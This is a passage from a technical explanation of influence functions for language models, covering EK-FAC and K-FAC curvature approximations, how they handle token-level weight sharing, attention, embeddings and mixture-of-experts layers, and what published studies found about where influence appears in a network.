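$$(G_\ell+\lambda I)^{-1}\mathrm{vec}(V)\approx\mathrm{vec}\Big(Q_S\Big[\big(Q_S^\top VQ_A\big)\oslash(\Lambda+\lambda)\Big]Q_A^\top\Big),$$

where $\oslash$ is entry-by-entry division, with the eigenvalues laid out in the same shape as $V$. In practice the whole calculation goes as follows.

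1. Run training text through the model, sample labels from its predictions, and average $aa^\top$ and $gg^\top$ to get $A$ and $S$ for each layer.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of both factors.
3. Generate pseudo-gradients again, rotate them into the coordinates of the eigenvectors, and average the squared entries to get $\Lambda$.
4. For each query, rotate the gradient, divide by $\Lambda+\lambda$ and rotate back.
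5. Take the dot product of the result with the gradient of each candidate training example.

Only the last two steps depend on the query.

Grosse and colleagues set $\lambda$ separately for each layer, at one tenth of the layer's average eigenvalue. If the code omits a constant factor from the loss, $\Lambda$ and $\lambda$ both change by that factor, so every score is rescaled equally and the ranking stays the same. Setting $\lambda$ by layer also slightly changes the meaning of the score. In the proximal Bregman response function, the penalty for moving the weights is stronger in layers with high curvature than in layers with low curvature, whereas a single $\lambda$ would penalise all movement equally.

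### What it costs to store

For each layer, EK-FAC has to store the eigenvectors of $A$, which take $M^2$ numbers, those of $S$, which take $P^2$, and the $MP$ eigenvalues. Relative to the layer's own $MP$ weights, the storage is

$$\frac{M^2+P^2+MP}{MP}=\frac MP+\frac PM+1 .$$

A square layer needs the least storage relative to its size, at three times its parameter count. The layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs needs $0.25+4+1=5.25$ times its parameter count, or 352 million numbers for 67 million weights. At four bytes each, those numbers take up 1.4 gigabytes, while the weights take up 0.27. The eigenvectors of $S$ account for three quarters of the total, because they contain as many numbers as the square of the output dimension, the layer's longer side. A layer with 16,384 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs the same total, but most of it is for the eigenvectors of $A$.

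This is far less than 18 petabytes. Wang and colleagues calculate how the requirements scale for a network with a fixed number of equally wide layers and $D$ weights in total. The memory for EK-FAC grows in proportion to $D$ and the time for the eigendecompositions as $D^{3/2}$, compared with $D^2$ and $D^3$ for the full matrix. Still, five times the model's size is a burden when the model itself barely fits in memory.

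For their 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues therefore made another approximation inside each layer. They split the inputs and the outputs into two halves each, and set to zero the entries of $A$ and $S$ that connect one half with the other. Each factor becomes a pair of blocks with half the side length, so storing it takes half the memory. In the layer with 67 million weights, total storage falls by less than half, from 5.25 to about 3.1 numbers per weight, because the eigenvalues still need one number per weight. The eigendecompositions also take about a quarter of the compute, and each one needs memory for a much smaller matrix.

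The split discards further correlations, and the choice of which ones is somewhat arbitrary, because the hidden units of an MLP have no natural order that determines which half they fall in. The team compared influence scores with and without the split for five queries on their model with 810 million parameters, where they could run both versions. They report a slight decrease in correlation with the scores from the unsplit EK-FAC. This comparison shows how much the split adds to EK-FAC's existing error in the smaller model, but the team did not repeat it at 52 billion parameters, the size for which they needed the split.

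## What changes when one weight matrix processes every token?

K-FAC's derivation assumes that a layer's gradient on one example is a single outer product, $g\,a^\top$. In a transformer, each weight matrix processes every token of the sequence, an arrangement called weight sharing, so the gradient is a sum of outer products. If $a_t$ and $g_t$ are the layer's activations and output gradient at token $t$ of a sequence with $T$ tokens, the layer's pseudo-gradient is

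$$\mathcal D\theta_\ell=\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_t\otimes g_t .$$

The curvature block is the average outer product of this sum with itself, which has a term for every pair of tokens:

$$G_\ell=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{t'=1}^{T}a_ta_{t'}^\top\otimes g_tg_{t'}^\top\Big].$$

When one weight matrix processes a sequence of 512 tokens, the sequence contributes 262,144 terms to that matrix's curvature, one for each ordered pair of tokens. K-FAC can treat the 512 terms that pair a token with itself like separate examples, but the original method does not account for the other 261,632.

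### How correlation between tokens changes the curvature

Grosse and colleagues describe two extreme cases. If the tokens' contributions are independent and follow the same distribution, the terms that pair different tokens average to zero, and the block is $T$ times the single-token block. If every token contributes the same gradient, those terms don't cancel, and the block is $T^2$ times the single-token block. For 512 tokens, the two blocks differ by a factor of 512.

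In either case, one could fit K-FAC to single tokens and multiply by a constant. But real text lies between the extremes, and its position depends on the direction in weight space. Suppose the contributions along some direction have the same variance at every token and correlation $\rho$ between any two tokens. The curvature in that direction is then the single-token value times

$$T\,\big[1+(T-1)\rho\big].$$

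With $T=512$ and $\rho=0.01$, the bracket is about 6.1, so the curvature is about six times what it would be if tokens were independent. Grosse and colleagues expect directions tied to grammatical roles to be largely independent from token to token, and directions tied to a text's topic to be correlated over long distances. If that is right, multiplying the curvature in every direction by $T$ underestimates it in the topic directions, and the inverse then exaggerates influence through them.

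The correlation between gradients at different tokens comes from attention. The labels for the pseudo-gradients are drawn independently at each position, so the gradients at two tokens can be correlated only if some prediction depends on the layer's output at both. In earlier layers this happens because attention carries a token's vector into many later predictions. No attention follows the last MLP, so its output at a token affects only the prediction at that token, and the products of gradients at different tokens average to exactly zero.

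The same mixing makes per-token scores hard to interpret. Grosse and colleagues split a training sequence's influence into one part per token, which is easy because the training gradient is a sum over tokens. However, $a_t$ contains information from earlier tokens, and $g_t$ contains information from later predictions. If attention gathers the meaning of a sentence at its full stop, the full stop may receive a high score even though deleting it would change little.

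### Fitting the eigenvalues to the summed gradient

Grosse and colleagues use the eigenvalue correction in EK-FAC to deal with weight sharing. They compute $A$ and $S$ as if every token were a separate example and take the eigenvectors of both. Then they fit the eigenvalues to the exact pseudo-gradients, summed over the tokens of each sequence:

$$\Lambda_{ii}=\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[(Q_A\otimes Q_S)^\top(a_t\otimes g_t)\big]_i\Big)^{2}\Big].$$

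The calculation must sum the tokens' contributions along each eigenvector before squaring. If two tokens contribute 2 and 3, the squared sum is 25, while the sum of squares is 13. If they contribute 2 and −3, the squared sum is 1, while the sum of squares is still 13. Summing first therefore adjusts for correlation between tokens separately for each eigenvector, instead of applying one factor to the whole layer.

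The method still misses correlations between tokens whose gradients lie along different eigenvectors. Take the two outer products from the earlier K-FAC example, $(2,0,0,0)$ and $(0,0,0,3)$, and let them belong to two tokens of one sequence instead of two separate examples. The summed gradient is $(2,0,0,3)$, and the exact block is

$$\begin{bmatrix}4&0&0&6\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\6&0&0&9\end{bmatrix}.$$

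The eigenvectors are again the four weight axes, so EK-FAC produces $\mathrm{diag}(4,0,0,9)$. This gets the 4 and the 9 right but omits the off-diagonal 6. When the products came from separate examples, the off-diagonal entries were zero, so EK-FAC was exact.

Omitting the 6 changes the inverse. The exact block has zero curvature in the direction that raises the first weight by 3 units and lowers the last by 2, because the two effects cancel. EK-FAC gives this direction a curvature of about 5.5. With damping of 0.5, its influence estimate for two gradients that both point this way would be less than a tenth of the correct value. For two gradients along $(2,0,0,3)$, where the exact curvature is 13, the estimate would be almost twice the correct value.

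A dataset of one sequence is the worst case for this error. Over many sequences, the off-diagonal entry stays large only if the two contributions keep the same relative sign. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that EK-FAC could miss significant terms if the correlations between tokens don't align with its eigenvectors.

### K-FAC-expand and K-FAC-reduce

Plain K-FAC has no eigenvalue correction to fall back on, so it needs another way to handle the sum. Eschenhagen, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures*, distinguish two versions. K-FAC-expand drops every term that pairs different tokens and treats $N$ sequences of $T$ tokens as $NT$ examples:

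$$G_\ell\approx\Big(\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_{n,t}a_{n,t}^\top\Big)\otimes\Big(\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}g_{n,t}g_{n,t}^\top\Big).$$

K-FAC-reduce first collapses each sequence into one outer product, using the mean activation $\bar a_n=\frac1T\sum_t a_{n,t}$ and the summed output gradient $\hat g_n=\sum_t g_{n,t}$:

$$G_\ell\approx\Big(\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bar a_n\bar a_n^\top\Big)\otimes\Big(\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\hat g_n\hat g_n^\top\Big).$$

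Each version suits a particular kind of loss. The expand setting has one loss term per token, as in translation. In the reduce setting, the model pools its tokens into a single output before computing the loss, as when a vision transformer averages an image's patches to classify it. Next-token prediction has a loss term at every position, so it belongs to the expand setting, and *Scalable Thermodynamic Second-order Optimization* (2025) explicitly places language generation there. A language model trained to give one label to a whole text would be in the reduce setting.

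Eschenhagen and colleagues prove that each version is exact in its own setting for a deep linear network with squared-error loss. In the expand case, the network processes each position separately, so the dropped terms are zero. In the reduce case, the pooling must be a plain sum or average. Every position then receives the same output gradient $g$, so $\sum_t a_t\otimes g$ is a single outer product. The proof fails for a weighted average with unequal weights.

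A transformer satisfies neither set of conditions, even without its nonlinear functions. Eschenhagen and colleagues analyze an attention-only network with the softmax removed. The output at one position depends on the keys and values at all positions, and both approximations fail for the key and value weight matrices. So next-token prediction matches K-FAC-expand in the form of the loss, but this doesn't guarantee an accurate curvature matrix.

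The two-token example shows how the versions fail. The last column gives the entry that links the first and last weights.

| Method | Input 1 to output 1 | Input 1 to output 2 | Input 2 to output 1 | Input 2 to output 2 | First and last weight together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 4 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| EK-FAC | 4 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| K-FAC-expand | 2 | 18 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| K-FAC-reduce | 1 | 9 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.5 |

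K-FAC-reduce keeps some of the link between tokens but loses the pairing of each activation with its gradient within the sequence. Both versions of K-FAC give the highest curvature to a weight whose true curvature is zero.

Eschenhagen and colleagues list the method of Grosse and colleagues as K-FAC-expand. That label describes how the method computes $A$ and $S$, and therefore its eigenvectors, but its eigenvalues come from the summed gradients and include correlations that K-FAC-expand drops. Eschenhagen and colleagues also note that earlier work on transformers divided the activation factor by $N$ instead of $NT$, which makes the whole approximation $T$ times larger. The two choices match the two extreme cases, since dividing by $NT$ gives the factor $T$ for independent tokens and dividing by $N$ gives $T^2$ for identical ones. The choice doesn't affect EK-FAC, because rescaling a factor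 leaves its eigenvectors unchanged and the fitted eigenvalues replace the old ones.

### Earlier assumptions for images and recurrent networks

Weight sharing was a problem for K-FAC before transformers. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every location in an image, and a recurrent network applies the same matrix at every time step. According to Eschenhagen and colleagues, K-FAC-expand is the same as the version Grosse and Martens derived for convolutions in 2016 and the simplest version Martens and colleagues proposed for recurrent networks in 2018. Grosse and Martens stated their assumptions about activations and gradients, but most work on transformers adopted the formula without discussion.

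The earlier papers also made probabilistic assumptions about how the contributions from different locations or time steps depend on one another. Grosse and colleagues did not adopt these because it wasn't clear that they would hold for transformers. A recurrent network passes information from one step to the next, so one might expect dependence to weaken with distance. In a transformer it might not, because attention can connect a token directly to another hundreds of positions earlier, and the text determines which tokens it connects.

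*Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (2019), an early application of K-FAC to a transformer, dealt with another kind of weight sharing. Its model used the same matrix to embed tokens and, transposed, to compute output scores. Each Kronecker factor therefore combined activations from one use with gradients from the other.

A more recent shortcut avoids statistics for individual tokens. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (Quinzan, Munir and colleagues, 2026) takes the summed gradient matrix for each sequence, scales it to unit length, multiplies it by its own transpose and averages over sequences. Pairs of different tokens therefore contribute to the factor. In the two-token example, the gradient matrix is $\mathrm{diag}(2,3)$, which gives an input factor of $\mathrm{diag}(4,9)/13$. The usual factor, computed from activations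 alone, is $\mathrm{diag}(2,0.5)$, so the two methods assign the higher curvature to different inputs.

Quinzan and colleagues keep only one of the two factors for each weight matrix and omit the eigenvalue correction. They use the size of the estimated weight change to detect batches of prompts that lead a model to write insecure code. Good detection doesn't require accurate influence scores for individual training examples, so their results are weak evidence about this way of handling tokens.

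### Why the loss must be a sum over tokens

Pseudo-gradients require a summed loss because only the sum is the negative log-probability of the whole sequence. Let $G$ be the Gauss-Newton matrix of the summed loss. The averaged loss is $1/T$ times as large, so its Gauss-Newton matrix is $G/T$. But each pseudo-gradient also shrinks by $1/T$, and the outer product of the pseudo-gradient with itself shrinks by $1/T^2$:

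$$\mathbb E\Big[\frac{\mathcal D\theta}{T}\,\frac{\mathcal D\theta^\top}{T}\Big]=\frac{G}{T^2}\;\neq\;\frac{G}{T}.$$

The estimate is too small by a factor of $T$, and in practice the factor can be larger. Dangel and colleagues show that PyTorch's averaged cross-entropy loss divides by the number of examples in the batch times the number of labels per example. For a batch of 8 sequences of 512 tokens each, the divisor is 4,096.

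If every sequence has $T$ tokens, averaging the loss over tokens before computing pseudo-gradients makes the estimated curvature too small by a factor of $T$. This does not change the ranking if the damping scales with the eigenvalues, but a fixed damping value becomes $T$ times stronger relative to the estimated curvature. If sequences differ in length and the code averages each one separately, no single constant can correct the error. For example, a 64-token document gets eight times too much weight in the curvature matrix relative to a 512-token document. The safe procedure is to sum the loss when computing pseudo-gradients, even if the training code averaged it, and to apply any averaging afterwards.

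### Evidence on whether the choice matters

The choice between expand and reduce makes little difference to the number of training steps. When Eschenhagen and colleagues trained a graph neural network to a fixed target, expand needed 51% of the steps of a standard optimiser and reduce needed 49%. For a vision transformer, expand needed 72% and reduce 76%. Reduce is faster to compute, taking 70% of the time that expand needed on a small GPT-2-style language model. This saving matters less for influence functions, which require only one estimate of the curvature.

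Another experiment in the same paper is closer to influence functions because it used the curvature matrix for more than choosing training steps. It used K-FAC to set the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, in an image classifier. K-FAC-expand gave a lower test loss than K-FAC-reduce, even though image classification is in the setting reduce was designed for. The losses were 0.42 for expand and 0.70 for reduce without data augmentation, and 0.24 and 0.35 with it. With augmentation, however, reduce had slightly higher accuracy.

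*Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Mlodozeniec, Eschenhagen and colleagues, 2025) directly tested how the choice affects influence scores. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. The team retrained one on random halves of a small image dataset and measured the linear datamodeling score (LDS), using the best damping value for each method.

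| Approximation | LDS with expand | LDS with reduce |
|---|---|---|
| K-FAC | 0.206 | 0.075 |
| EK-FAC | 0.267 | 0.188 |

Expand was clearly better, with standard errors below 0.01. The eigenvalue correction narrowed the gap but did not close it. This is unsurprising because the correction keeps each version's eigenvectors, which differ. For comparison, using one retrained model per subset as the predictor scored 0.503.

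The diffusion loss sums the errors over every value in the output image, so it is in the expand setting, like next-token prediction. This makes expand the better default for language models. But the diffusion model used a squared-error loss and a different architecture, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues say they cannot easily attribute the difference from the training results to any one cause.

No comparable test on a language model seems to have been published. The nearest evidence concerns the eigenvalue correction, which EK-FAC uses to account for correlations between tokens. Sindlinger and colleagues found that the correction did not clearly improve attribution in GPT-2-type models, and used plain K-FAC for their main experiments. They applied both methods to compressed gradients, and their training examples were single sentences. The factors $T$ and $T^2$ differ less for short sequences,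 so the correction may matter more for documents of several hundred tokens.

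## Which parts of a transformer are covered, and what is lost by leaving the rest out?

Few influence studies of language models use every weight. K-FAC and EK-FAC give each layer its own term in the influence score, so leaving out a layer removes only that layer's term. The remaining sum is still an influence estimate, but in terms of the proximal Bregman response function, it describes a model that can adjust only the included weights to fit a training example.

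How hard it is to include a layer depends on the form of its gradient and the size of its Kronecker factors. The table gives the factor sizes for a model with token vectors of 4,096 entries, MLPs that expand them to 14,336, and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

| Part of the model | Weights | Entries in input factor | Entries in output factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key, value or attention-output projection | 16.8 million | 16.8 million | 16.8 million |
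| MLP gate or up-projection | 58.7 million | 16.8 million | 205.5 million |
| MLP down-projection | 58.7 million | 205.5 million | 16.8 million |
| Token embedding | 524 million | 128,000 (diagonal) | 16.8 million |
| Output layer | 524 million | 16.8 million | 16.4 billion |
| One normalisation step | 4,096 | none | none |

### MLPs, plain and gated

The two matrices of a plain MLP are the standard case, and K-FAC needs no assumptions for them beyond the usual ones.

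Many current models use a gated MLP, for which *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) gives the formula

$$W_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. All three matrices are still ordinary linear layers, and the gate and up-projections can share an input factor because they have the same input $x$. But the multiplication makes K-FAC's independence assumption less plausible. If $g_h$ is the gradient with respect to the product, the output gradient of the up-projection is $g_h\odot\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}x)$. This gradient depends directly on $x$ through the gate, but K-FAC treats it as independent of $x$.

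The multiplication also couples the gate and up-projections, and K-FAC ignores this coupling because it gives each matrix its own block. Suppose a network's output is the product of two weights, $ab$, with both equal to 1, and the pseudo-gradient at the output has a mean square of 1. Raising either weight has the same effect on the output, so all four entries of the exact curvature matrix are 1. Consider a query and a training example that both have the gradient $(1,1)$. Ignoring sign and with damping close to zero, the exact score is 1. With separate blocks the score is 2, because the approximation counts the same change in the output twice.

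Doubling every score would not change the ranking. In a real MLP, though, the amount of double counting depends on how strongly the gradients of the two matrices are correlated, which differs between directions in weight space.

### Attention projections

Eschenhagen and colleagues class the query and key matrices, and any linear projection of the attention output, as linear layers with weight sharing. K-FAC therefore applies to each one, and the query, key and value projections can share an input factor. The trouble comes from what happens to their outputs. If $q_i$ is the query vector at position $i$, $k_j$ the key vector at position $j$, and $d_h$ the length of both, the attention score is

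$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} .$$

Attention scores depend only on the products of queries and keys. Doubling all the query weights and halving all the key weights therefore leaves the model's outputs unchanged, unless the model normalises queries and keys separately. The exact Gauss-Newton matrix has zero curvature along this kind of joint change. An approximation with separate blocks for the query and key matrices cannot represent how they interact, so it gives the same change positive curvature.

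The softmax adds a constraint of its own. Raising all of position $i$'s scores by the same amount leaves its attention unchanged, so the slopes of the loss with respect to $s_{ij}$ add up to zero over $j$. It follows that the output gradients of the key projection cancel over the whole sequence:

$$\sum_j\frac{\partial L}{\partial k_j}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_i q_i\sum_j\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}}=0 .$$

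K-FAC-reduce builds its output factor from the sum of the output gradients over tokens, which is zero for the key matrix. It therefore gives the key matrix no curvature, and only the damping keeps the inverse finite. K-FAC-expand instead overestimates the curvature, because it drops the cross-token terms that would cancel the per-token ones. For example, if the activation along some input direction has the same value at every token, the true curvature of the key weights in that direction is zero, but K-FAC-expand makes it positive. EK-FAC can get this right if one of its eigenvectors lies close to that direction, because it sums the gradients over tokens before squaring.

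The gradients at the key projection sum exactly to zero in GPT-2-type models. The sum is no longer exactly zero in the many newer models that use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position.

The approximation also depends on how a model stores its weights. Some models store the query, key and value weights as one fused matrix with three times as many outputs. K-FAC then fits a single output factor that includes correlations among the three gradients at the same token, which separate factors discard. For the model in the table, the fused factor has 151 million entries, compared with 50 million for the three separate factors combined, and its eigendecomposition takes about nine times as much computation. Including these correlations may improve the approximation only slightly, because attention mostly connects the query at one token with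 keys at other tokens.

One can also split the matrices further, by attention head. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that can store gradients separately for each head. Using a separate curvature block for each of 32 heads would cut the query projection's output factor from 16.8 million entries to about half a million, but would ignore correlations between heads. Two studies that both "apply K-FAC to attention" may therefore invert quite different matrices.

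### Embeddings, the output layer and normalisation

Looking up a token's embedding is the same as multiplying the embedding matrix by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that token's place and zeros elsewhere. The product of two different entries of a one-hot vector is always zero. The input factor is therefore diagonal, and its entries are the tokens' frequencies:

$$A=\mathrm{diag}(p_1,\dots,p_V).$$

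For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, this takes $V$ numbers instead of $V^2$, and inverting it only requires taking their reciprocals. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *dattri-LLM* that the gradients of embedding layers also have a compact factored form, so storage is not a reason to leave these layers out.

As a side effect, however, the approximation gives more weight to the gradients of rare tokens. K-FAC gives the weights of token $v$ the curvature $p_vS$, with the same output factor $S$ for every token. Before damping, the inverse multiplies a token's gradient by $1/p_v$, so a word that occurs once in a million positions gets a thousand times the multiplier of one that occurs once in a thousand. Search engines weight rare words more heavily for a similar reason, and doing so may help here too. For the rarest tokens, though, the multiplier depends mostly on the damping. EK-FAC measures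 a separate set of eigenvalues for each token, but a token absent from the sample of text gets eigenvalues of zero, so its multiplier is $1/\lambda$.

The output layer has the reverse shape. Its input factor is modest, but its output factor has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. At 128,000 tokens that makes 16.4 billion entries, or 66 gigabytes at four bytes each, and EK-FAC needs a matrix of eigenvectors of the same size. This one factor has more entries than many language models have weights. Its exact form is simple enough, since the output gradient at a token is the vector of predicted probabilities $p$ minus the one-hot vector of the sampled label:

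$$S=\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big].$$

Keeping only the diagonal would make the layer feasible to compute, but it would discard the competition between tokens that the second term describes. In models that use one matrix for both the embedding and the output layer, leaving out the output layer also leaves out the embedding.

K-FAC cannot factor the curvature of normalisation weights, because each weight multiplies a single entry of the token vector, which makes the gradient an entry-by-entry product rather than an outer product. But the full curvature block for 4,096 weights has only 16.8 million entries, which is small enough to invert directly. One can also keep just its diagonal.

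Even a small group of weights can distort a score that ignores curvature. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, trained a small convolutional news classifier with 21,222 weights outside its embedding, 102 of them biases. They scored examples with TracIn, which adds up gradient dot products from several points in training. The biases hardly changed during training, yet their gradients were as large in total as those of all the other weights. When they left the biases out of the score, deleting the top-ranked examples moved the test predictions almost twice as far. Using an inverse curvature matrix should weaken this effect, because weights with large gradients on every example have high curvature.

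### Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single MLP with many smaller ones, the experts. As *RouterInterp* (2026) describes the standard design, a small matrix called the router computes one score per expert for each token, a softmax turns the scores into weights $r_i(x)$, and only the set $\mathcal T$ of the $k$ highest-scoring experts processes the token:

$$y=\sum_{i\in\mathcal T}r_i(x)\,E_i(x).$$

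Each expert consists of ordinary linear layers, so K-FAC applies to it. But each expert needs its own factors, and only the tokens that reach it contribute to them. In the language model OLMoE, the router picks 8 of 64 experts for each token, and *MoE Lens* (2026) puts each expert's share at 12.5% of tokens if the load is even. A million tokens of text would then give each expert 125,000.

*XPERT* (2026) shows that a few experts in OLMoE are heavily used across code, scientific papers and instructions, which leaves fewer tokens for the others. If an expert has 4,096 inputs but receives only 1,000 tokens, at least 3,096 eigenvalues of its input factor are zero, and the damping alone determines how much a gradient counts in those directions.

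The curvature block of a rarely used expert should be small, because most tokens don't reach it. Code can easily get this wrong by averaging an expert's statistics over only the tokens that reached it. For an expert that handles 1% of the tokens, this makes the block 100 times too large. Setting the damping in proportion to each layer's eigenvalues doesn't help, since the expert's term in the score still comes out 100 times too small. A busy expert's term is nearly right, so the error changes the ranking.

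The router is a linear layer with one output per expert, so its factors are tiny, but its gradient misses changes in which experts are selected. *ProbMoE* (2026) explains that the set of selected experts stays fixed as the router's scores change slightly, then jumps when two experts swap ranks. Standard training ignores these jumps and sends gradients only through the weights of the experts already selected. An influence function that uses these gradients can therefore measure whether a training example would make the model rely more on expert 3 than on expert 7, but not whether it would send a token to expert 12 instead.

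This is correct for an infinitesimal reweighting, because no token changes its experts. It may not be correct for deleting a real document, which can make tokens switch experts, and work on other kinds of attribution suggests that these switches matter. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) predicts how a model's output changes when one expert replaces another. Correcting for later layers choosing different experts improved the predictions and changed which combinations of experts ranked as important. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) examines a method that divides a model's output among its input tokens. On a mixture-of-experts model, the method left part of the output unassigned, and this remainder shrank when the choice of experts was frozen. In some models with softmax routing, though, freezing the choice did not bring the remainder close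 to zero.

The router's weights also multiply the experts' outputs, which could produce the same double counting as in a gated MLP. *SPHERE* (2026) measured the curvature of a mixture-of-experts network that controls a reinforcement learning agent, and found that the curvature shared between router and experts was small compared with the curvature inside each. K-FAC also came close to the Gauss-Newton values at the experts' output layers. These results are encouraging, but the network was not a language model, and the paper tested the curvature matrix rather than influence scores.

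There appears to be no published test of influence functions on mixture-of-experts language models or on state-space models such as Mamba, which replace attention with a running state that each token updates. Most of the weights in a state-space model sit in linear projections that suit K-FAC. The rest control how fast the state decays and how much each token adds to it, and they act again at every step, so their gradients lack the outer-product form that K-FAC assumes. The nearest work, *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026), traces the predictions of a state-space image classifier to regions of the input image rather than to training data. It required special rules for the recurrent memory and the input-dependent updates.

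### What published studies include

Grosse and colleagues computed influence only through the MLP weights and treated attention, embeddings and normalisation as fixed. Their first reason was simplicity, and they added that MLPs hold most of a transformer's weights and that earlier research had located factual knowledge there. The MLP has two thirds of the weights in each block when the attention matrices are square and the MLP expands vectors fourfold, and it has 72% in the gated model in the table.

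The share of weights covered does not measure the share of influence captured. Grosse and colleagues expected to miss some patterns that pass through the other weights, but they did not quantify the loss. The argument from factual knowledge also applies only to some queries. If a training document mainly teaches a model where to look in its context, much of the effect probably runs through the attention query and key matrices, and an MLP-only score can register it only indirectly.

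Later studies differ in which layers they cover. Sindlinger and colleagues describe their K-FAC as a factorisation of the model's linear layers, without a restriction to MLPs. Quinzan and colleagues, working with code models of 3 to 7 billion weights, returned to MLPs and used only the up- and down-projections. For each matrix, they used only the factor for the model's narrower token vectors. With the sizes in the table, this means inverting a factor with 16.8 million entries and skipping the one with 205.5 million.

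A study's purpose can also determine which weights are covered. In *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) split a vision-language model at one layer and insert a component there that breaks activations down into interpretable features. They apply EK-FAC only to the weights above the split because they want to know which features carry a training example's influence. The score therefore omits anything the example taught the lower layers.

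Even when a study covers all the other linear layers, the output layer is the natural one to leave out because its factor is so large. Compressing the gradients first would remove that obstacle. None of these studies retrains a language model to compare its chosen layers with the full network, so what is lost by leaving out attention must largely be inferred from other evidence.

### Where influence appears in the network

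Grosse and colleagues took 50 queries to their 52-billion-parameter model, found the 500 most influential training sequences for each, and averaged the MLP contributions to the influence score over nine groups of layers. The influence was spread almost evenly from the bottom layers to the top.

Part of this evenness may come from the method. If a layer's curvature block has eigenvalues $\sigma_i$, the average influence of a pseudo-gradient $g_\ell$ on itself is, apart from its sign,

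$$\mathbb E\big[g_\ell^\top(G_\ell+\lambda I)^{-1}g_\ell\big]=\sum_i\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_i+\lambda}.$$

Because $\lambda$ scales with each layer's average eigenvalue here, multiplying all of a layer's gradients by ten leaves the sum unchanged. A layer therefore cannot dominate merely because its gradients are large, and layers of equal size with similarly spread eigenvalues get similar totals. The top sequences for a particular query need not follow the same pattern, but this makes an even average less surprising.

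The differences between queries are more informative. For memorised quotations and simple factual completions, influence was mostly in the upper layers. For mathematics, programming and translation, it was concentrated in the middle layers. For role-playing queries, it was mostly in the middle layers, with some in the lowest and highest. The 810-million-parameter model had roughly the same patterns, but less consistently.

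The team then reranked the 10,000 most influential sequences for a query using only the upper, middle or lower third of the layers. One query asked the model to complete "Inflation is often measured using" with "the Consumer Price Index". With the upper third, the top result was a passage about that index in India, and with the lower third it was a news report on the latest index figures. With the middle third, it was a text about trade deficits, personal income and consumer confidence that never mentions the index by name.

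Grosse and colleagues conclude that scores from the final layer alone probably miss important patterns. The examples support this, although the candidate sequences had already ranked highly on a score that used all the MLPs. An abstract match also does not necessarily change the model's output more than a less abstract one. The experiment cannot show whether attention weights would have ranked the sequences differently.

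### The case for the embedding layer, and the reply

Researchers who wanted cheap scores long used only the last layer. Yeh and colleagues argued for the other end of the network. Their diagnosis was a "cancellation effect": many examples push the same last-layer weights in opposite directions, so each example gets a large score even though the pushes largely cancel. For a set of weights $W$, they measured it by comparing the size of the individual gradients with the distance that the weights actually moved. With $c$ for a saved point in training and $\eta_c$ for the learning rate there, the ratio is

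$$C(W)=\frac{\sum_c\sum_i\eta_c\,\lVert\nabla_W L(z_i)\rVert}{\sum_c\lVert W_{c+1}-W_c\rVert}.$$

To test the scores, they deleted the training examples that a method ranked as most helpful to a test prediction, retrained the model, and measured the change in its output for the correct class. If the method is good, that output should drop a lot, and it should rise when the most harmful examples are deleted instead. TracIn gave these results on the small news classifier, averaged over different numbers of deletions.

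| Weights used | Cancellation ratio | Change after deleting helpful examples | Change after deleting harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer (embedding) | 1,863 | −0.077 | 0.045 |
| Second layer | 2,019 | −0.075 | 0.022 |
| Third layer | 3,126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Last layer | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All layers | 2,368 | −0.065 | 0.046 |

Influence scores from the embedding layer are clearly better than scores from the last layer, but hardly better than scores from the full network. For the larger transformer classifiers, Yeh and colleagues compared embeddings with the last layer but not with the full network. On a BERT model fine-tuned to detect toxic comments, deleting 10 to 100 helpful examples changed the output by −0.100 when embedding scores were used to choose them and by −0.013 when last-layer scores were used. On news topics, the changes were −0.166 and −0.021. The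 gap was smaller for a RoBERTa model, with changes of −0.030 and 0.001.

Embedding scores can reflect meaning as well as shared words, because the gradient of a word's embedding passes back through all the layers above and so depends on the context. Yeh and colleagues compared the gradients for "not" in pairs of sentences. The gradients' similarity was 0.34 when both sentences used "not" as a plain negation and had the same label, −0.12 when the labels differed, and −0.05 when one sentence used it in "not only". The dot product has a nonzero term only for tokens that both texts contain, but texts with few words in common can still match through the start and end markers that every input shares. In a test restricted to such texts, with the embeddings frozen during training, embedding scores beat scores from the last layer, and the advantage disappeared when the team removed the common tokens.

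It is unclear how far this carries over to EK-FAC on a language model. Yeh and colleagues limit their claim about the last layer to models trained to produce a single classification score, and say that it may not hold for generated text. They used no curvature matrix for the embedding because they considered the calculation infeasible, but their estimate assumes a dense matrix, and K-FAC's diagonal input factor avoids most of that computation. Including curvature did not improve last-layer results in their tests. On toxic comments, a last-layer influence function scored −0.008, no better than last-layer TracIn.

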